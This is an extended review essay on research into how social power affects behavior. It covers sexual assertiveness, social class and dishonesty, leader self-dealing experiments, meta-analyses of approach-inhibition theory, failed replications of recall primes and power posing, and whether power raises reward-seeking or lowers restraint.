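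Both men and women who felt powerful were more comfortable initiating sex and refusing it. They said more clearly what they wanted and less often went along with sex they didn't want. This is a form of directness, and being able to say no makes people better off.

The less attractive behavior was associated with the *partner's* power. People who saw their partner as having little influence were less willing to compromise and less understanding when the partner didn't want sex. So two people with equal influence might treat their partners quite differently, depending on how much influence each partner has. This is easy to miss because the approach-inhibition theory defines power as relative. A study that compares "powerful" with "powerless" people can't show whether someone is inconsiderate because they feel strong or because the other person seems weak.

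The third study also examined whether people kept pressing a partner who had declined, which is closer to wrongdoing. A person's own power did not predict this behavior, and neither did the partner's power or the combination of the two.

Overall and colleagues conclude that giving both partners more power should reduce harmful sexual behavior. But they measured power rather than assigning it, so both partners in happier or kinder couples might simply report having more influence. The researchers did check that sexual satisfaction and desire couldn't account for the results. People may also be reluctant to admit, even in an anonymous questionnaire, that they pressure their partners.

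### Why social class is a poor substitute for power

Many popular accounts of how power corrupts rely on a paper about social class. Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), including Keltner, reported seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In the first two, observers watched traffic and judged drivers' social class from their cars, and drivers of higher-status cars broke the law more often. In the laboratory studies that followed, upper-class participants were more likely to make unethical decisions, take valued goods from others, lie in a negotiation and cheat to win a prize.

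Most of this behavior is plainly norm-breaking, but the road studies haven't replicated. In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both studies with larger samples and preregistered plans, and found no evidence that higher-status people behaved worse. They also point out that researchers in economics and sociology had found that higher-status people behaved more ethically and generously.

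FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat parts of the 2012 paper. Two failed and one had mixed results. The mixed results came from four studies by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) on greed, which the original paper had used to explain the class difference. When they combined their results with those of the original study, people's attitudes to greed did not affect how class and unethical behavior were related.

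Even if every replication had succeeded, we would have learned little about power, because social class and power are different things. A rich heir who has never employed anyone has high social class but no subordinates, while a prison guard on a modest wage can decide whether someone gets to call home. Class also combines many things that may affect behavior separately. *Social Class and Unethical Behavior* mentions income, education, tastes and ideas about what is appropriate, as well as opportunities for different kinds of wrongdoing and how much people gain from them. A warehouse worker without an expense account, for example, can't make false expense claims. Judging class from a car adds more uncertainty, since the driver may have leased or borrowed it.

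David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky (2015), in *Social Class, Power, and Selfishness*, tried to separate power from other aspects of social class. Income predicted unethical behavior but education did not, as one would expect if the influence that money buys is what matters. Participants' sense of power statistically accounted for the effect of class, and when the researchers manipulated power directly, they found the same pattern as with class.

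Higher-class participants cheated more when they would benefit, and lower-class participants cheated more when somebody else would. Pacific Standard's *Rich or Poor, We All Behave Badly* describes one of the experiments, in which participants played a dice game and could claim a lottery entry if their rolls added up to 14. Some participants would keep the entry, while others had to give it to a person of their choosing. The researchers had rigged the game so that the total could never exceed 12, so anyone who claimed a 14 was lying. This is a clear improvement on the hypocrisy experiment, where researchers could only detect cheating on average.

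In *Does Social Class Impel Bad Behaviour*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Dubois compares cheating to help someone else to robbing a bank to pay a friend's rent, which is still robbery. If power generally weakened people's respect for rules, powerful people should also cheat more for others, and they didn't. Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky therefore think that power makes people more selfish, and that selfish people break rules when the rules are in their way.

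On this reading, proposition 12 is partly wrong about what power does. The reading also suggests that lacking power won't keep people honest when a friend or relative stands to gain. Omar may be scrupulous about expenses and still lie for a colleague without hesitating.

### Leaders with other people's money

The strongest experiments on self-dealing gave participants actual power over real money. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues objected in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) that most studies of power ask participants to remember or imagine having power, then measure something with little at stake.

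In their first study, the researchers randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to pay themselves and their followers, who were in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise the followers' total by 20, or gain 50 points by lowering that total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 points by taking 180 from the followers. The instructions numbered the options and didn't label any of them antisocial.

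Bendahan and colleagues varied power by giving leaders one or three followers and by including or leaving out the fourth option. The last column shows the estimated share of leaders who enriched themselves at their followers' expense.

| Followers | Largest gain on offer | What that gain costs each follower | Leaders who took a selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 60 points | 39% |
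| 3 | 50 points | 20 points | 61% |
| 1 | 150 points | 180 points | 59% |
| 3 | 150 points | 60 points | 78% |

Selfish choices doubled from the least powerful leaders to the most powerful, but other things in the table changed along with power. When a leader has three followers, the same 60-point loss is spread over three people, so each loses only 20. A leader may find it easier to take a little from each of several people than a lot from one. The fourth option is also a bigger temptation, since someone who wouldn't cheat a follower for 50 points might do it for 150.

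Leaders in this study broke no explicit rule, so the result is about selfishness. In a second study, the researchers added a norm. Before anyone knew who would lead, they asked all the participants what a responsible leader should choose, and then told them the results. About 81% endorsed the default, 16% the generous option, and 3% the selfish one.

The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. Each leader started with one follower. For a randomly chosen group of 72, the researchers added two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and the original options throughout. Leaders earned $59 on average, a lot for an experiment of this kind.

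Among leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't take the selfish option, 47% of those with low power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. Power was assigned at random, and the leaders who took the option broke a norm they had endorsed about an hour earlier. No other study in this area measures norm-breaking so directly while also assigning people real power.

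The gap of 28 percentage points probably overstates the effect, because the group that was about to get more power was already somewhat more selfish in the first stage, when every leader had the same power. At that stage, the researchers' model put the chance of making no selfish choices at 50% for the low-power group and 40% for the other group, a difference presumably due to chance. The change within each group is a fairer measure. The figure stayed at about 50% in the low-power group, while in the other group it fell from 40% to 34% and then to 22%.

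Most of that fall came in the third stage, when the very selfish option appeared. The effect of adding followers in the second stage was weaker and might have been chance (p = .06). This matters for what the experiment says about people's consciences. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction with an equation that amounts to

U(x) = L + l·x − k(p)·max(x − n, 0)

L is what the leader starts with, x is how far the leader goes in taking from the followers, and l is the gain from each step. The norm n is the largest x that other people consider acceptable. Each step beyond n causes the leader discomfort k, which the researchers assume gets smaller as the leader's power p increases.

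Their results fit that assumption but don't require it. In the equation, going three times as far past the norm causes three times the discomfort. Suppose instead that breaking the norm at all feels as bad as losing 80 points, however much one takes. A leader who feels this way will turn down 50 points and accept 150 without any change in conscience. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to increase a leader's power while keeping both the prize and the harm to each follower the same.

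Leaders who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty started out less selfish, but power increased their selfish choices about as much as it did other leaders'. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone, though it affected both. Building on this result, Mead and colleagues (2018) suggest that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic, in particular by making them feel entitled to exploit others, and that this should happen most in people with high testosterone.

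The powerful leaders became more selfish, but not because they had less to fear from their followers. No follower could punish a leader or learn who the leader was, whether the leader had one follower or three. Even without that threat, 44 of the 94 low-power leaders who had endorsed the norm never took the extra money in ten rounds.

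## How well does the evidence hold up?

Many of the experiments on power had fewer than 100 participants, and some of their results would have lost statistical significance if one or two people had acted differently. Researchers can partly make up for this with a *meta-analysis*, in which they collect all the studies they can find on a question, convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving more weight to the more precise results. Two teams have done this for the approach-inhibition theory, and both conclude that the evidence supports it.

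### The two meta-analyses

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 1,712 results from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants. They tested the theory's predictions about attention, thinking, emotion and behavior, and concluded that the evidence mostly supports it. Power was more strongly associated with approach outcomes, such as attention to rewards, than with inhibition outcomes, such as attention to threats. Emotion accounted for more of the link between power and behavior than thinking did.

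Emotion's role is hard to establish from studies that measure power, mood and behavior at the same time, because a good mood may make someone feel powerful rather than the reverse.

In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey reports that power correlates with helping others and speaking up, but also with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine and thinks it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. That would explain the mixed findings, but average correlations can't establish it. Researchers would need to know what people were like before they got power, then check whether kind people became kinder and aggressive people more aggressive. The experiment with Swiss business students came close to this test, but power made even the more honest leaders more selfish, which doesn't fit the caffeine comparison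 well.

The other meta-analysis is smaller but gives a better idea of how large the effects are. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 261 results from 154 papers from 2003 to 2023. They sorted 61 kinds of behavior into approach and inhibition, then split each group into "positive" and "negative" behaviors. Because the true correlation may differ between settings, they also estimated the range that contains 80% of the true correlations.

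| Behavior | Results | Average correlation with power | Range for 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approach | 193 | 0.204 | −0.143 to 0.506 |
| Positive approach (speaking up, innovating) | 113 | 0.213 | −0.120 to 0.503 |
| Negative approach (dishonesty, aggression) | 80 | 0.192 | −0.171 to 0.509 |
| All inhibition | 68 | −0.141 | −0.425 to 0.169 |
| Positive inhibition (helping, donating) | 41 | −0.074 | −0.368 to 0.233 |
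| Negative inhibition (silence, withdrawal) | 27 | −0.237 | −0.474 to 0.031 |

The correlation of 0.192 between power and harmful behavior, such as dishonesty and aggression, matters most for whether power corrupts. Its square is 0.037, so power and harmful behavior share less than 4% of their variation. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more powerful half of people would also be in the worse-behaved half, compared with 44% of the less powerful half. This difference is of almost no help in predicting whether a particular manager will lie, but it could still matter in a large company or a government, where powerful people make thousands of decisions that affect others.

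Even 0.192 is higher than the correlation researchers observed. Questionnaires are imprecise, which weakens correlations, so Wei and Jiao adjusted their figures to estimate what perfect measurements would show. Before the adjustment, they report a correlation of only 0.113 for negative approach, which is probably a misprint. They report unadjusted averages of 0.180 for positive approach and 0.171 for all approach behavior, but if the negative figure were 0.113, the overall average would be about 0.15. A negative figure of about 0.16 would fit the other two, and would mean that the two measures, before adjustment, shared about 2.5% of their variation.

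Results also vary widely around the averages. For negative approach, the correlations range from −0.171 to 0.509. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, these limits imply that people with more power behave *better* in about a quarter of settings. Wei and Jiao attribute more than 90% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than to chance.

Culture may explain some of the variation in results. Wei and Jiao used an index of *power distance*, which measures how far people in a country accept that power is unequal. Israel scores 13, the United States 40, China 80 and Malaysia 104. The link between feeling powerful and approach behavior was stronger in countries with higher scores. By their estimate, the correlation should be roughly 0.16 higher in China than in the United States, a large difference given that the average correlation is 0.233. They suggest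 that powerful people feel less constrained where others rarely question them. But the same pattern could appear if researchers in different countries study different behaviors or use different methods.

### When helping counts as inhibition

Wei and Jiao's category of "inhibition" is broader than its name suggests. It includes silence, withdrawal and compliance, which fit the theory's idea of holding back, but also helping, donating, trusting people and self-sacrifice by leaders, because such behavior involves attention to others. Giving money to charity isn't holding back in any ordinary sense. Four psychology researchers sorted the behaviors and largely agreed, but this shows only that they applied the same idea consistently.

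The division between the categories is also hard to justify. Cooperating and sharing knowledge count as approach, while helping counts as inhibition. If Omar shows a new colleague how the accounting software works, a researcher could classify that as either. Giving to charity to impress people counts as approach, but ordinary giving counts as inhibition.

Wei and Jiao found a correlation of −0.074 between power and the helpful kind of inhibition, with a p-value of .063. This isn't good evidence that powerful people help less, and Sabey and colleagues found that they help more. Without the helpful behaviors, the link between power and inhibition strengthens from −0.141 to −0.237, which is slightly stronger than the link with approach behavior. These figures don't refute Sabey and colleagues' finding that the approach associations are larger, since Sabey and colleagues used far more studies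 and also looked at attention, thinking and emotion. But they do show that such a comparison can depend on how researchers classify behaviors.

Wei and Jiao also tried to separate a person's formal position from their sense of power. The two correlated at 0.424, so they shared only about 18% of their variation. Sense of power was more clearly linked to behavior. A high position was only weakly linked to approach behavior (0.093), and it went with slightly more inhibition (0.088), where the theory predicts less.

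The second result became stronger when Wei and Jiao took people's sense of power into account. Among people who felt equally powerful, those in higher positions showed more inhibition, with a standardized coefficient of 0.166 (on a scale similar to a correlation's). Wei and Jiao suggest that some people in high positions don't realize how much power they have, feel helpless, and hold back.

A simpler explanation is that "inhibition" includes helping. If senior staff help others more because it's part of their job, they will score as more inhibited in the analysis. Wei and Jiao themselves use the result to explain why some people in high positions act in ways that benefit others. The result comes from only five papers, and the reported numbers contain a mistake. The 80% range for the link between position and inhibition runs from 0.161 to 0.553, but it should include the average, which is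 0.088.

Wei and Jiao's conclusion that feeling powerful matters more than holding a position has a similar weakness. They counted recall primes and role-playing experiments as evidence about the *sense* of power, and measures such as rank and the power of chief executives as evidence about position, so the comparison is partly between research methods. Employees who rate both their own influence and their own behavior in one questionnaire may answer both parts generously, which would create a correlation that company records wouldn't. Together, the two kinds of power explain only about 4% of the variation in approach behavior, and Wei and Jiao calculate that sense of power accounts for 89% of that share.

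### Who changed, the powerful or the powerless?

Without a control condition, a study can't show whether the powerful or the powerless changed. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies in which power was the presumed cause and found that 257 (64.4%) compared only high power with low power. Another 71 compared only high power with a control condition, and three compared only low power with a control condition. Only 68 (17%) included all three groups.

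Researchers often attributed the difference between high-power and low-power participants to high power, even without a control condition. Schaerer and colleagues could code the discussion sections of 242 such studies. In 52.5% of them, the researchers described it as an effect of high power, and in only 6.2% as an effect of low power.

Schaerer and colleagues then ran their own experiment twice, with 900 people each time. They preregistered the second run, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. Each participant described someone from work who reported to them, had equal power, or was their boss. Half then rated how likely they would be to speak first with that person, for instance in a brainstorming meeting. The other half rated statements about *objectification*, or treating someone as a means to an end. One statement was that they thought more about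 how the other person could be useful to them than about how they could be useful in return. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Participant's position | Speaking first, run 1 | Speaking first, run 2 | Objectification, run 1 | Objectification, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the other person | 5.74 | 5.43 | 4.54 | 4.43 |
| Equal | 5.25 | 5.13 | 3.93 | 3.81 |
| Below the other person | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.43 | 4.55 |

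The results for speaking first fit the theory, but about two thirds of the gap between bosses and subordinates came from the subordinates' reluctance. In the second run, this might be because the high-power task had less effect on how powerful people felt than the low-power task did. That explanation doesn't work for the first run, where the bosses' sense of power was about as far above the equals' as the subordinates' was below it.

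Objectification followed a different pattern. Bosses and subordinates both scored well above equals and didn't differ significantly from each other. Proposition 5 of the theory says that power makes people see others as a means to their own ends. Comparing only bosses with equals would have supported this, while comparing only bosses with subordinates would have shown no significant effect of power. With all three groups, it looks as if the inequality itself matters, whichever side a person is on. Schaerer and colleagues argue that people enter unequal relationships at work largely for what they can get out of them, such as a finished project for the supervisor and a salary for the subordinate.

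These were ratings of a particular relationship, though, not observations of behavior. Some of the answers may just reflect how offices work. Letting the boss speak first is good manners in many workplaces, and "I tend to contact this person when I need something" accurately describes how a lot of people deal with their boss. The experiment doesn't show that either side would treat a stranger as a tool.

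### Do recall primes work?

Schaerer and colleagues' participants kept the same person in mind throughout. With a typical recall prime, the memory has to influence a later task that is unrelated to it. Many experiments on power depend on this carryover, so a failure to replicate one of them bears on the others too.

Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported in 2012 that recalling power made people better at golf putting and darts. The two groups' putting scores differed by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect for a few minutes of writing. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the true effect could have been anywhere from tiny to very large.

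Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment twice and also tried tracing and word-search tasks. In their first golf experiment, 73 students putted eight times each. Those who had recalled having power made 4.25 putts on average, and the control group made 4.05. Across the experiments, with 603 participants, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. When Cusack and colleagues added the original results to their own, the difference was 0.19 standard deviations, and the interval only just excluded zero.

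The approach-inhibition theory doesn't say that power makes anyone better at golf, so this isn't strong evidence against it. The golf experiments exposed a more important problem with the recall prime. In the first experiment, independent raters scored how much power the writer had in each story, and the high-power stories averaged 5.43 out of 8, compared with 1.25 for the control stories. The students had clearly followed the instructions. But when asked how much they had felt in charge of the situation they described, the high-power group averaged 3.53 out of 5 and the control group 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So someone can write a convincing story about having power without remembering that they felt in charge.

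In the second golf experiment, the high-power group did report feeling more in charge and putted somewhat better, but the difference in putting was not significant. That difference shrank when Cusack and colleagues removed the participants whose stories didn't match their assigned group, which counts against the possibility that the prime works when it produces the right feeling.

In 2017, Joris Lammers, David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky responded to doubts about recall primes by arguing that the memory has to come easily for the prime to work. A student who struggles to think of a time they had power might conclude that they don't usually have any. The idea is reasonable, and Schaerer and colleagues' data happen to fit it. Their first run admitted only people who had been a boss, a subordinate and a peer at work, and writing about being the boss raised their sense of power by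 0.71 standard deviations compared with the control group. In the second run, which didn't use the same screening, the increase was only 0.25. Writing about having a boss lowered the sense of power by about the same amount both times, perhaps because almost everyone has had a boss.

The two runs also recruited from different websites, so the screening may not explain the difference. And when researchers propose an explanation only after a replication fails, they can say of any failure that the memories didn't come easily enough. A fair test would measure or control the ease of recall and state the expected result in advance.

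The evidence is also mixed on whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one replication attempt, which Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) ran as part of a large project called Many Labs 3. It found no evidence for the effect. But Schaerer and colleagues cite a 2016 study with high-power, low-power and control groups that found power reduced perspective-taking.

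Other kinds of primes may still affect behavior. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) combined 351 studies that compared people who incidentally came across a prime, such as the word "church", with a neutral control group. The average effect on behavior was 0.37 standard deviations and held up after several adjustments for publication bias. But reading a word in passing differs from writing about one's own past, so the result supports recall primes only indirectly.

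### Power posing

Another way to make people feel powerful is to change how they sit or stand. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported an experiment in which 42 participants held either expansive or cramped postures for a couple of minutes. The expansive group felt more powerful and was more willing to gamble. Their testosterone also rose, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell. The idea became very popular, partly because it suggested that anyone could gain the benefits of power just by changing posture.

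In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried a similar procedure with 200 people. Participants in expansive postures again said they felt more powerful, but they didn't take more risks, and their hormones didn't change in the way the original study had reported. The following year, Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effect. Researchers who have since analyzed the published studies together disagree about whether there is good evidence for the effect, partly because they included different sets of studies.

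The risk-taking results are the most interesting for the approach-inhibition theory. Wei and Jiao's results suggest that the feeling of power drives behavior, but Ranehill and colleagues raised that feeling without changing risk-taking. The increase may have been too small to matter, or participants may have said they felt powerful because they had guessed what the pose was for. Either way, asking people how powerful they feel isn't enough to establish that an experiment has recreated the psychological effects of power.

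### What pooling can and cannot repair

Averaging many studies reduces the effect of chance. If each experiment has 50 participants, the bolder students may happen to land mostly in the high-power group in some experiments and mostly in the low-power group in others, but most of these imbalances will cancel out. A meta-analysis can also reveal variation that no single study could, such as the apparent differences between countries.

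Averaging studies doesn't help if the studies included are unrepresentative. Suppose power has no effect on lying, and 200 teams run an experiment on it. By chance alone, about five will find that powerful people lie significantly more. If only those five teams publish, anyone who averages their results will find a convincing effect of power on lying.

A literature can go wrong in this way even when it contains many studies. A dissertation by Frankenbach describes simulations in which selective publication, together with researchers trying several analyses until one worked, produced significant meta-analytic results even when the true effects were tiny or zero. It also describes a meta-analysis of self-control training that found a small average effect, probably inflated by publication bias.

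To guard against publication bias, Wei and Jiao included master's and doctoral theses, which often report results that no journal would print. They also calculated how many missing studies with an average effect of zero it would take to make each result non-significant. For negative approach behavior, the number was 6,971, far above the 410 that a common rule of thumb requires. For the helpful kind of inhibition, it was only 139, below the required 215. Even the high number is limited reassurance, because the missing studies might have found effects in the opposite direction instead of none. The calculation also can't detect published studies whose researchers chose their analyses to get a significant result.

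Some better evidence suggests that the experiments aren't all flukes. In *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?*, Galinsky, Turek and colleagues (2024) applied *p-curve* analysis to 270 significant results from experiments on power. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05 if none of the effects are real, but concentrated near zero if the effects are real. They were concentrated near zero, and the analysis estimated the experiments' average statistical power at 84%, which means that exact repeats of the experiments should give a significant result about 84% of the time.

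The best-known experiments may not be this strong. When experiments have 84% statistical power, fewer than one in ten significant results should have a p-value between .025 and .05, but the experiments on blackjack, the fan, the dice and the cookies all reported p-values of .03 or .04. Four experiments can't overturn an average across 270, but that average could include many weak studies alongside some very strong ones. Statisticians have also criticized p-curve for making its estimates look more precise than they are. Every result in the analysis came from an experiment with both a high-power and a low-power group, so the analysis can show that power makes a difference without showing which group changed.

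Averaging can't fix the other weaknesses of a research design either. If most studies lack a control condition, averaging their results won't supply one. With another hundred surveys, we could measure the correlation between power and dishonesty more exactly, but we still wouldn't know whether power makes people dishonest or dishonest people are more likely to gain power.

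## Does power press the accelerator or release the brake?

Even if power does make people act more freely, averages don't show why. Suppose Dana orders $40,000 worth of equipment in the first week as head of the department. Dana may want the equipment more than before, or may have wanted it for years and only now stopped worrying about what would happen if it proved a waste of money. The order looks the same either way, but the consequences for restraint differ. If Dana just wants equipment more, we learn little about how Dana will treat Omar. If Dana has stopped worrying, Dana may now do anything that worry used to prevent, including a few things Omar would welcome.

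### Four explanations

The approach-inhibition theory allows for both changes, but its best-known idea is that power presses the accelerator. Powerful people have more rewards around them, and rewards activate the approach system. The W. P. Carey School of Business article on Sabey's meta-analysis also describes power as an accelerator.

Pike and Galinsky (2020), in *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, reviewed two decades of research and concluded the opposite. They argue that powerful people think failure is less likely and expect it to hurt less. Powerful people are also less aware of what others think and feel, so acting seems less socially risky to them, and they face fewer distractions from their goals.

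These brakes aren't all forms of fear. If Dana used to avoid mocking Omar's presentations because Omar might complain to human resources, that was threat-based restraint. If Dana avoided it because it would hurt Omar, that was value-based restraint, and power could weaken it without changing Dana's values at all. Dana would only have to stop noticing Omar's face. (Distraction seems a strange thing to call a brake. A driver who puts the phone away may arrive sooner, but the brakes are the same as before.)

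Hirsh, Galinsky and Zhong (2011), in *Drunk, Powerful, and in the Dark*, compare power with alcohol and anonymity, which can also lead to either kind or cruel behavior. Their explanation resembles Gray's revised theory, in which conflict between goals activates the inhibition system. Normally several possible responses come to mind and conflict, so the person pauses. If only one response is salient, nothing conflicts with it and the person goes ahead. Alcohol does this by depleting mental resources, anonymity by making people care less about looking good, and power by activating the approach system. In this model, pressing the accelerator releases the brake. In Dana's case, she is so taken with what the equipment could do that the arguments against buying it barely come to mind.

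Hirsh told Live Science that people act on the first behavior that comes to mind before they have time to consider the consequences. Galinsky gave the example of a scream from a dark alley, where even a very good person might hesitate before rushing in to help. According to their model, that person would hesitate less if the danger didn't come to mind, and someone whose first thought was to run away would run sooner.

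In Guinote's account, power makes people put more effort into whatever goal is active and ignore whatever doesn't serve it. The goal can come from a person's role or character, the task in front of them, or an opportunity that turns up. A hospital manager with more power will pursue the active goal harder, whether that goal is shortening waiting times or getting promoted.

The explanations predict different outcomes when a temptation is unrelated to the task. Suppose Dana has to finish a budget by six o'clock, and at four a supplier calls to offer her a free ticket to a match that starts at five.

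| Explanation | What power changes | Dana's chance of leaving for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reward-seeking | The ticket attracts Dana more | Goes up |
| Weaker brakes | A late budget seems less serious, but the ticket is also less distracting | Could go either way |
| Fewer competing responses | Dana thinks mainly of one option | Goes up if the match is more salient, down if the budget is |
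| Stronger goal pursuit | Dana concentrates harder on the budget | Goes down |

This would be a good experiment because stronger reward-seeking and stronger goal pursuit predict opposite results. The researchers would have to establish beforehand which goal was active. Otherwise, if Dana left for the match, someone could say that the phone call had activated the goal of having fun. Tests of the competing-response model need the same precaution, because it's easy to decide afterward that whatever a person did was the most salient option.

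*From Power to Inaction* suggests another way to separate the explanations, by studying ambivalent people. It argues that feeling powerful makes people trust their own reactions more. Someone entirely in favor of a plan becomes more likely to act, but someone with strong feelings on both sides trusts both and should become less likely to act. The competing-response model predicts that ambivalent people will become more likely to act if power pushes one side out of mind. The US soldiers avoided decisions more when they held the higher command, which fits the ambivalence argument fairly well, but nobody measured their ambivalence, and their greater responsibility could also explain the avoidance.

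### Wanting more or worrying less

Choices alone often can't distinguish an accelerator from a brake. Suppose someone has a chance p of gaining an amount g, and otherwise loses an amount l. Let a be the weight that the person gives to gains, and b the weight they give to losses. They will accept the gamble if

a·p·g > b·(1 − p)·l

Most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. In the formula, this means b is larger than a. Take a coin toss that pays $150 for heads and costs $100 for tails. If a is 1 and b is 2, the left side is 75 and the right side is 100, so the person refuses. Lowering b to 1.2 reduces the right side to 60, and the person accepts. But the person also accepts if b stays at 2 and a rises to 1.5, which makes the left side 112.5. An experimenter who sees only the choice can't tell whether gains have become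 more attractive or losses less frightening.

Pike and Galinsky claim that failure seems less likely, which corresponds to a higher p, and feels less painful, which corresponds to a lower b. Stronger reward-seeking could correspond to a higher a. Anderson and Galinsky's studies of optimism are about p. To learn about a and b, researchers have to ask about gains and losses separately.

In *Power and loss aversion*, Inesi (2010) predicted that power would make gains seem better and losses seem less bad. The first experiment used a classic riskless test of loss aversion and found that people with power were less loss averse. The next two experiments examined gains and losses separately, using two scenarios and two different measures. Power reduced how threatening people expected a loss to be, but it did not make them expect more from a gain. This is the most direct evidence for the brake account,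 because the same experiments could also have detected an effect on gains.

*Power Affects Motivation to Approach Reward but Not General Reward Sensitivity* (Lin and Schmid, 2019) provides some evidence on the other side. The study used electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity, to examine how people with power respond to money. High-power participants were more driven to approach monetary rewards but not more sensitive to them in general. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a full paper, but it suggests how both results could be right. Powerful people may expect no more pleasure from $150 than anyone else does, yet still be quicker to pursue it. The formula leaves this out because it has a number for how much people value a gain but none for how much energy they put into pursuing it.

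Cao and Yang (2024), in *The Relationship between Power, Sense of Power, and Cognitive Flexibility*, tested this differently, using Chinese versions of the BIS/BAS questionnaire and a sense-of-power scale. They evidently had well over a thousand participants, since a correlation of only −0.05 was statistically significant. People who felt more powerful scored higher on punishment sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.42, whereas they should score lower if power releases the brake by making people less sensitive to punishment. Sense of power also correlated positively, but slightly less strongly, with the three reward scales, at 0.33 for responsiveness to rewards, 0.34 for drive (how hard people go after what they want) and 0.39 for fun-seeking.

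Taken at face value, this contradicts both Pike and Galinsky and the original theory, which predicts that people without power are the ones sensitive to punishment. But the scores may be flawed, because punishment sensitivity correlated at 0.68 to 0.78 with the reward scales, which are supposed to measure separate systems. Some participants may have agreed with most statements and others with few, which would make all the scales rise and fall together. Holding the three reward scores constant, which Cao and Yang's published correlations make possible, should remove part of this problem. It reduces the correlation between feeling powerful and punishment sensitivity from 0.42 to about 0.17. The correlation is still positive, so these data don't support the brake account, but a small leftover correlation between two questionnaires is only weak evidence against it.

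Cao and Yang were mainly interested in cognitive flexibility, or how easily people switch between ways of thinking. They found that drive and fun-seeking each accounted for part of the link between feeling powerful and being flexible, and that punishment sensitivity did not. This doesn't clearly favor the accelerator, because the results for fun-seeking and punishment sensitivity were practically the same. The estimates were 0.033 for both drive and fun-seeking and 0.028 for punishment sensitivity. The confidence interval for punishment sensitivity (−0.006 to 0.063) just included zero, while the one for fun-seeking (0.003 to 0.063) just excluded it. Flexible thinking is also very different from the kind of behavior that either metaphor is about.

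Actually holding a position of power was almost unrelated to punishment sensitivity (a correlation of −0.07) and to the reward scales (−0.05 to −0.07). It was also almost unrelated to the sense of power (−0.06), which is surprising if the sense-of-power scale is supposed to measure how holding power feels.

The largest body of evidence that power presses the accelerator is the meta-analysis by Sabey and colleagues, in which power was more strongly associated with approach outcomes than with inhibition outcomes. But they classify "disinhibited behavior" as an approach outcome. If Dana speaks bluntly in a meeting only because Dana no longer fears the consequences, the brake has been released, but the bluntness is counted as evidence for approach. They also classify positive emotion as approach, though people can be cheerful because they have stopped being afraid.

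Comparing effects on attention is fairer, because attention to rewards and attention to threats are the same kind of outcome. Sabey reports that power increases attention to rewards more than it decreases attention to threats, which favors the accelerator. This doesn't contradict Inesi, because people can notice more opportunities without valuing each one more, and can notice a possible loss while minding it less than before. Power probably both presses the accelerator and releases the brake, but researchers can't yet say in what proportion.

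### Powerful people are often good at stopping themselves

In *Power and cognitive functioning*, Yin and Smith (2020) reviewed the research on power and self-control and concluded that powerful people do better on tests of self-control than people without power. If power simply impaired self-control, they should do badly on these tests.

In one such test, the Stroop task, participants see color words in ink of a different color, such as "red" in blue ink, and must name the ink color. Reading is so automatic that they have to stop themselves from saying the word. In a flanker task, participants respond to something in the center of the screen, often an arrow, and ignore what surrounds it. People with little power did worse on both tasks than people with more power. They also did worse on a working memory test that required them to keep updating what they held in mind.

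Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson predicted that power makes thinking more automatic. Yin and Smith object that most of the evidence for this is indirect. Researchers see powerful people using a stereotype or a rule of thumb and infer that they did it automatically, but people can also do so on purpose. *Process dissociation* estimates automatic and controlled processing separately. In a flanker task, people report which way the middle arrow points while the surrounding arrows point either the same way or the opposite way. The method assumes that a person keeps control of their attention with probability C and then answers correctly. When control fails, the person follows the surrounding arrows with probability A. On trials where the arrows agree, the chance of a correct answer is C + (1 − C)·A. On trials where they disagree, the chance of a wrong answer is (1 − C)·A. Subtracting the second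 from the first leaves C.

For example, someone who is right on 95% of the agreeing trials and wrong on 15% of the disagreeing ones has a control score (C) of 0.80. Their score for the automatic part (A) is 0.15 divided by 0.20, or 0.75. Researchers who used this method to study power found that power increased control and had no effect on the automatic part.

In the approach-inhibition theory, "inhibition" therefore means holding back because something might go wrong, while in the Stroop task it means overriding a habit to do what one has decided to do. Omar may constantly hold back in meetings and still find it hard to concentrate, perhaps because he is holding back. Yin and Smith suggest that people without power have to attend to every detail because the boss may change what matters at any moment. In one line of research they describe, people with little power who wrote about a value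 important to them no longer did worse at inhibitory control. This suggests that power isn't the only thing that can help, though the exercise may have made participants feel more powerful.

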